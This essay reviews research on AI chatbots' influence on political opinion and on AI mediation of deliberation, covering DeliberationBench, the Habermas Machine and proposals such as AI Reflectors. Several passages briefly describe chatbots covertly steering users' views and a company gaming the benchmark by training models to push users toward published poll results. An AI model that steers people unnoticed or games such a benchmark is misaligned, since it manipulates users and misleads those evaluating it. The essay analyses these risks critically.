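*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four Deliberative Polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, 29 on taxes, benefits, energy and voting and 36 on how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 Americans used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the proposals on one of twelve topics, chatted with one of six LLMs, and then rated the proposals again. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and were not instructed to persuade anyone. Three quarters of the participants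 discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, the control group, talked about travel.

Among participants who discussed their topic, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Hewitt and colleagues found that proposals that gained more support in the original polls also tended to gain more after the conversations, for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or answering the survey twice is unlikely to explain it. The association also held within each party and among people with different starting views.

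If these p-values come from simple correlations across the 29 and 36 proposals, they imply a correlation of about 0.4 in each set. The shifts in the polls would then account for less than a fifth of the variation in the shifts after the conversations. If the shifts followed a bell curve and were equally common in both directions, a correlation of this size would mean the LLMs and the polls moved average opinion the same way on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation is probably higher, since random error in both sets of surveys lowers the observed one.

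The polls and the conversations differed in how they affected disagreement. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although this rise was not reliably different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, but they did not test this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, even a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A simpler explanation is that people in a Deliberative Poll meet people who disagree with them.

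### Benefit, or only a shared direction?

If a poll and a chatbot both raised average support for new nuclear plants by half a point, the benchmark would count this as a match, even if the poll's participants heard engineers and critics argue about waste while the chatbot's users read an invented cost estimate. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in their essay about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that models could move users in the right direction through faulty or one-sided arguments.

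A push that is the same on every proposal also leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose opinion on three proposals shifts by +1, 0 and −1 points in a poll and by +3, +2 and +1 after a chat. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot moved opinion two points too far toward support on every proposal, and in the wrong direction on the last one.

The polls and the models may also share a slant. LLMs learn from public writing, including the kind of expert writing that organizers use for briefing materials, and perhaps from published reports of the polls. If that writing neglects an argument, both methods could move people away from it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can choose briefing materials neutrally, and add that an LLM might sometimes influence people for the better by departing from the poll.

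In *DeliberationBench*, participants discussed proposed rules for chatbots with a chatbot, which raises a conflict of interest. One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Hewitt and colleagues say that departures from the polls would be especially worrying if they benefited a model's maker. But the poll that supplied these proposals was a collaboration between Stanford and Meta, and Meta's model was one of the six. Agreement with the polls is therefore less reassuring on these proposals than on taxes or voting.

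The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly on any topic after correction for multiple tests. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging, and it does give some reassurance that no single company's model pushes users in its own direction. But it also raises a concern about homogenization, because if the models really do influence people alike, a group can't avoid a shared lean by switching to another company's model.

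The association is still useful for detecting problems. A zero or negative correlation would have suggested that chatbots' effects on opinion were unrelated or opposed to those of informed discussion, and the experiment gives evidence against that. But the benchmark would lose its value if companies used it as a training target, and its designers say it should not be used that way. A company could get an excellent score by training its model to steer users toward the published poll results.

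The same data may allow a better test of learning. Participants explained in writing whether and why their views had changed, but Hewitt and colleagues do not report an analysis of these explanations. Independent raters could check them for false claims and note whether they include any points for the other side.

### Did the polls' participants reconsider?

The 2023 poll on chatbots ran on Stanford's online platform, which uses an automated moderator. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderator manages a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds and lets groups vote to move on. Mendelson and colleagues add that it nudges quiet people to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. So for more than half the proposals, the standard for judging AI influence comes from discussions that an automated system helped run. Hewitt and colleagues do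 not say who moderated the other three polls, although Stanford was already using the platform in 2021. The moderator mainly controls who speaks and when, so it probably did not shift opinions in a particular direction, but the comparison is still not between AI and people deliberating without AI.

Goyal and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether deliberators reconsidered their views or merely conformed. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, the most sceptical person is still the most sceptical. If some sceptics and some supporters switch sides, people are more likely to have weighed the arguments for themselves. To measure how much the order changes, the researchers use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap places.

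In the 2023 poll, which also ran outside the United States, the median τ across the questions was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for people who only answered the surveys. This means that about 34% of pairs swapped places with deliberation and 31% without it. The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, but deliberation added only about three swaps per hundred pairs. The other swaps would have happened without deliberation, because people often answer the same question differently the second time.

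Even these additional swaps could come from conformity, because Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across all participants, who talked in separate rooms. Suppose two people in one room rate a proposal 2 and 6, and two in another rate it 4 and 10. If all four adopt their room's average, the first pair ends at 4 and the second at 7. The person who began at 4 now rates the proposal higher than the person who began at 6, although everyone conformed. Comparing only people from the same room would avoid this problem.

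Transcripts from a third event, with 617 participants from US colleges, offer some evidence that reasons mattered. Opinions moved further toward a proposal in rooms where people spoke in its favour, even among participants who said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. However, a vivid anecdote can mislead as well as inform. The event also had no control group, and some speakers may have changed their minds when they read the briefing, before the discussion began.

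### The dispute over consensus

Deliberation isn't necessarily meant to make opinions converge, even through good arguments. Defenders and critics of AI mediation disagree about how much agreement matters and what a group might lose in reaching it.

In their 2026 defence of AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues begin with a problem that Fishkin described. Democracies want to include everyone, give everyone an equal say and have people think carefully, but it is hard to do all three. A referendum includes everyone but requires no discussion, while the few members of a citizens' assembly discuss an issue thoroughly. Careful consultation can also be very slow. They cite the reform of US kidney allocation, which took 20 years to produce a widely praised system.

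They suggest that an AI mediator could ease this conflict. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the mediator would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in very large groups might produce bland statements.

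The strongest argument for AI mediation is that most people have no chance to deliberate about public decisions. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8% to 13% of those invited accept, and they cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore for the view that AI could let far more people take part. An online process without face-to-face contact may be worse than an assembly for the few who would have had a seat, but better for everyone else.

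Defenders can also point to surveys taken after the Habermas Machine sessions, in which people almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. This makes crude coercion unlikely, but it doesn't rule out steering, which people may not notice. For example, most participants who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' biased assistant considered its suggestions balanced.

Critics object that designing a system to maximize agreement reflects a misunderstanding of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal. On this view, people need communicative autonomy, which they lack if they can't contest how a system represents them. The Habermas Machine lets people criticize its drafts, so this part of the objection applies more strongly to systems that don't.

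Revel and Pénigaud object to naming the machine after Habermas for a related reason. For Habermas, people influence one another by giving reasons, and change their attitudes as they do so. "A mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation," they write. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, adds that friction between people helps them discover the values behind a disagreement.

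*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarizes Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that such technology depoliticizes politics. Tenants and landlords might all endorse a statement that housing should be affordable and well maintained, but that statement leaves out who should pay. If officials collect individual opinions through an AI mediator, they may also have less reason to negotiate with a tenants' union, which gives its members power they lack as individuals. A fairer summary wouldn't solve this problem, because the conflict is about money and power as well as misunderstanding.

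The critics make a good case against measuring deliberation by endorsement, especially since Low and colleagues found that popular statements can be too vague to act on. The critics' case against AI mediation in general is weaker, because a mediator could describe a conflict and leave the people involved to settle it through a vote, a negotiation or a campaign.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

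Two committee members support the car ban, one because she wants cleaner air and the other because he wants quieter streets for his café. They may disagree if the council proposes an exemption for noisy electric delivery vans. Two others disagree about the ban, but both think the decision depends on whether disabled residents can reach the clinic, so a trial of the shuttle bus might settle their dispute. A vote count would show agreement in the first pair and conflict in the second, although the second pair understand each other better.

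Researchers can measure the two kinds of agreement separately. The survey in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) asks participants to rate how far they agree with a list of considerations and, separately, to rank the possible policies. Comparing the answers before and after a discussion shows whether people came to see the issue in the same way, to want the same policy, or both. An AI that merely pushed everyone toward one policy might change the rankings without changing the ratings.

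A mediator could aim for the second kind of agreement. Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply, so it can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They also mention "meta-consensus", in which people who still disagree accept an outcome because the process was fair. This answers part of the critics' objection, but the Habermas Machine's main experiments tested statements of shared opinion, so they don't show whether people would endorse a clear account of their disagreement as readily.

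Revel and Pénigaud make disagreement central to their proposal for "AI Reflectors". An LLM would first ask each person open questions and offer facts, arguments or other people's experiences that might complicate their view. It would then describe where the participants agree, where their views can't be reconciled, and the reasons and emotions behind their positions. The chatbot that Li and colleagues tested did something similar to the first step and modestly improved the discussions that followed.

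An AI Reflector could also steer people, since the LLM would choose which facts and experiences to present. Revel and Pénigaud worry about this and that people would come to rely on the AI to form their opinions. They hope open questions would free participants from the agendas that organizers impose on citizens' assemblies. But the model would then set part of the agenda by choosing what to ask next and which differences to report.

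Simulating people is a poor substitute for asking them. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that groups of LLM agents scored 6.5 on a measure of perspective diversity, while human groups scored 18.8. Discussion also narrowed the spread of views among people but widened it among the agents. This matters for DeliberationBench because its designers hope to test new models on simulated users and run experiments with people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. They plan to validate the simulations first. A simulated individual may be more realistic than a simulated group, but these results suggest that the validation should cover the spread of opinions as well as the average.

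### Who chooses what the mediator aims for?

There is often no single correct way to summarize what a group wants. Revel and Pénigaud point out that different voting rules, such as the Schulze method and the veto core, can pick different winners from the same rankings, so whoever chooses the rule can decide the result.

An AI mediator makes similar choices less visibly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes to make them explicit by scoring each candidate statement with a formula:

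score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters. Erasure measures how much of the important criticism the statement leaves out. The weights α, β, γ and δ set how much each term counts.

Suppose a vague statement scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.2 for diversity, while a more specific one scores 0.7 for both, and they are otherwise equal. With weights of 0.8 for endorsement and 0.2 for diversity, the vague statement wins by 0.76 to 0.70. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the specific one wins by 0.70 to 0.62. Under the proposal, facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the weights before the deliberation and publish them in a signed "deliberation constitution".

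Letting each group choose its own weights would keep a provider from imposing one idea of fairness on everyone, but it would not remove bias in the model, because the same model would still write the candidate statements. If that bias changed the mind of one person in 40, a group of five would be very unlikely to notice it, but across a thousand such groups it would move about 125 people in the same direction.

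If one mediator serves thousands of groups, a single improvement or bad choice could affect them all. Burton and colleagues (2024) describe both benefits and risks of LLMs for collective intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems together. Riedl and De Cremer, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argue that AI can strengthen a group's memory, attention and reasoning, but can also weaken members' skills, amplify bias and reduce intellectual diversity.

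Tessler and colleagues ask who should train and deploy such a system but don't answer. A company has commercial interests, and a government running a consultation may prefer a particular result. Hewitt and colleagues point out that governments already regulate AI influence, citing EU rules on harmful manipulation and a US order against "woke AI". Neither the rules nor the order settles which objective a mediator should have.

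An independent body could run the test that the virtual assembly lacked by randomly assigning groups to mediators with different leanings or objectives, and publish the results. Using different companies' standard models might not be enough, because the six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in similar ways. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that the output of any such system should not be binding. Citizens can see that each vote counts once, but they can't check whether an LLM gave every comment equal weight or hold it responsible for the result.
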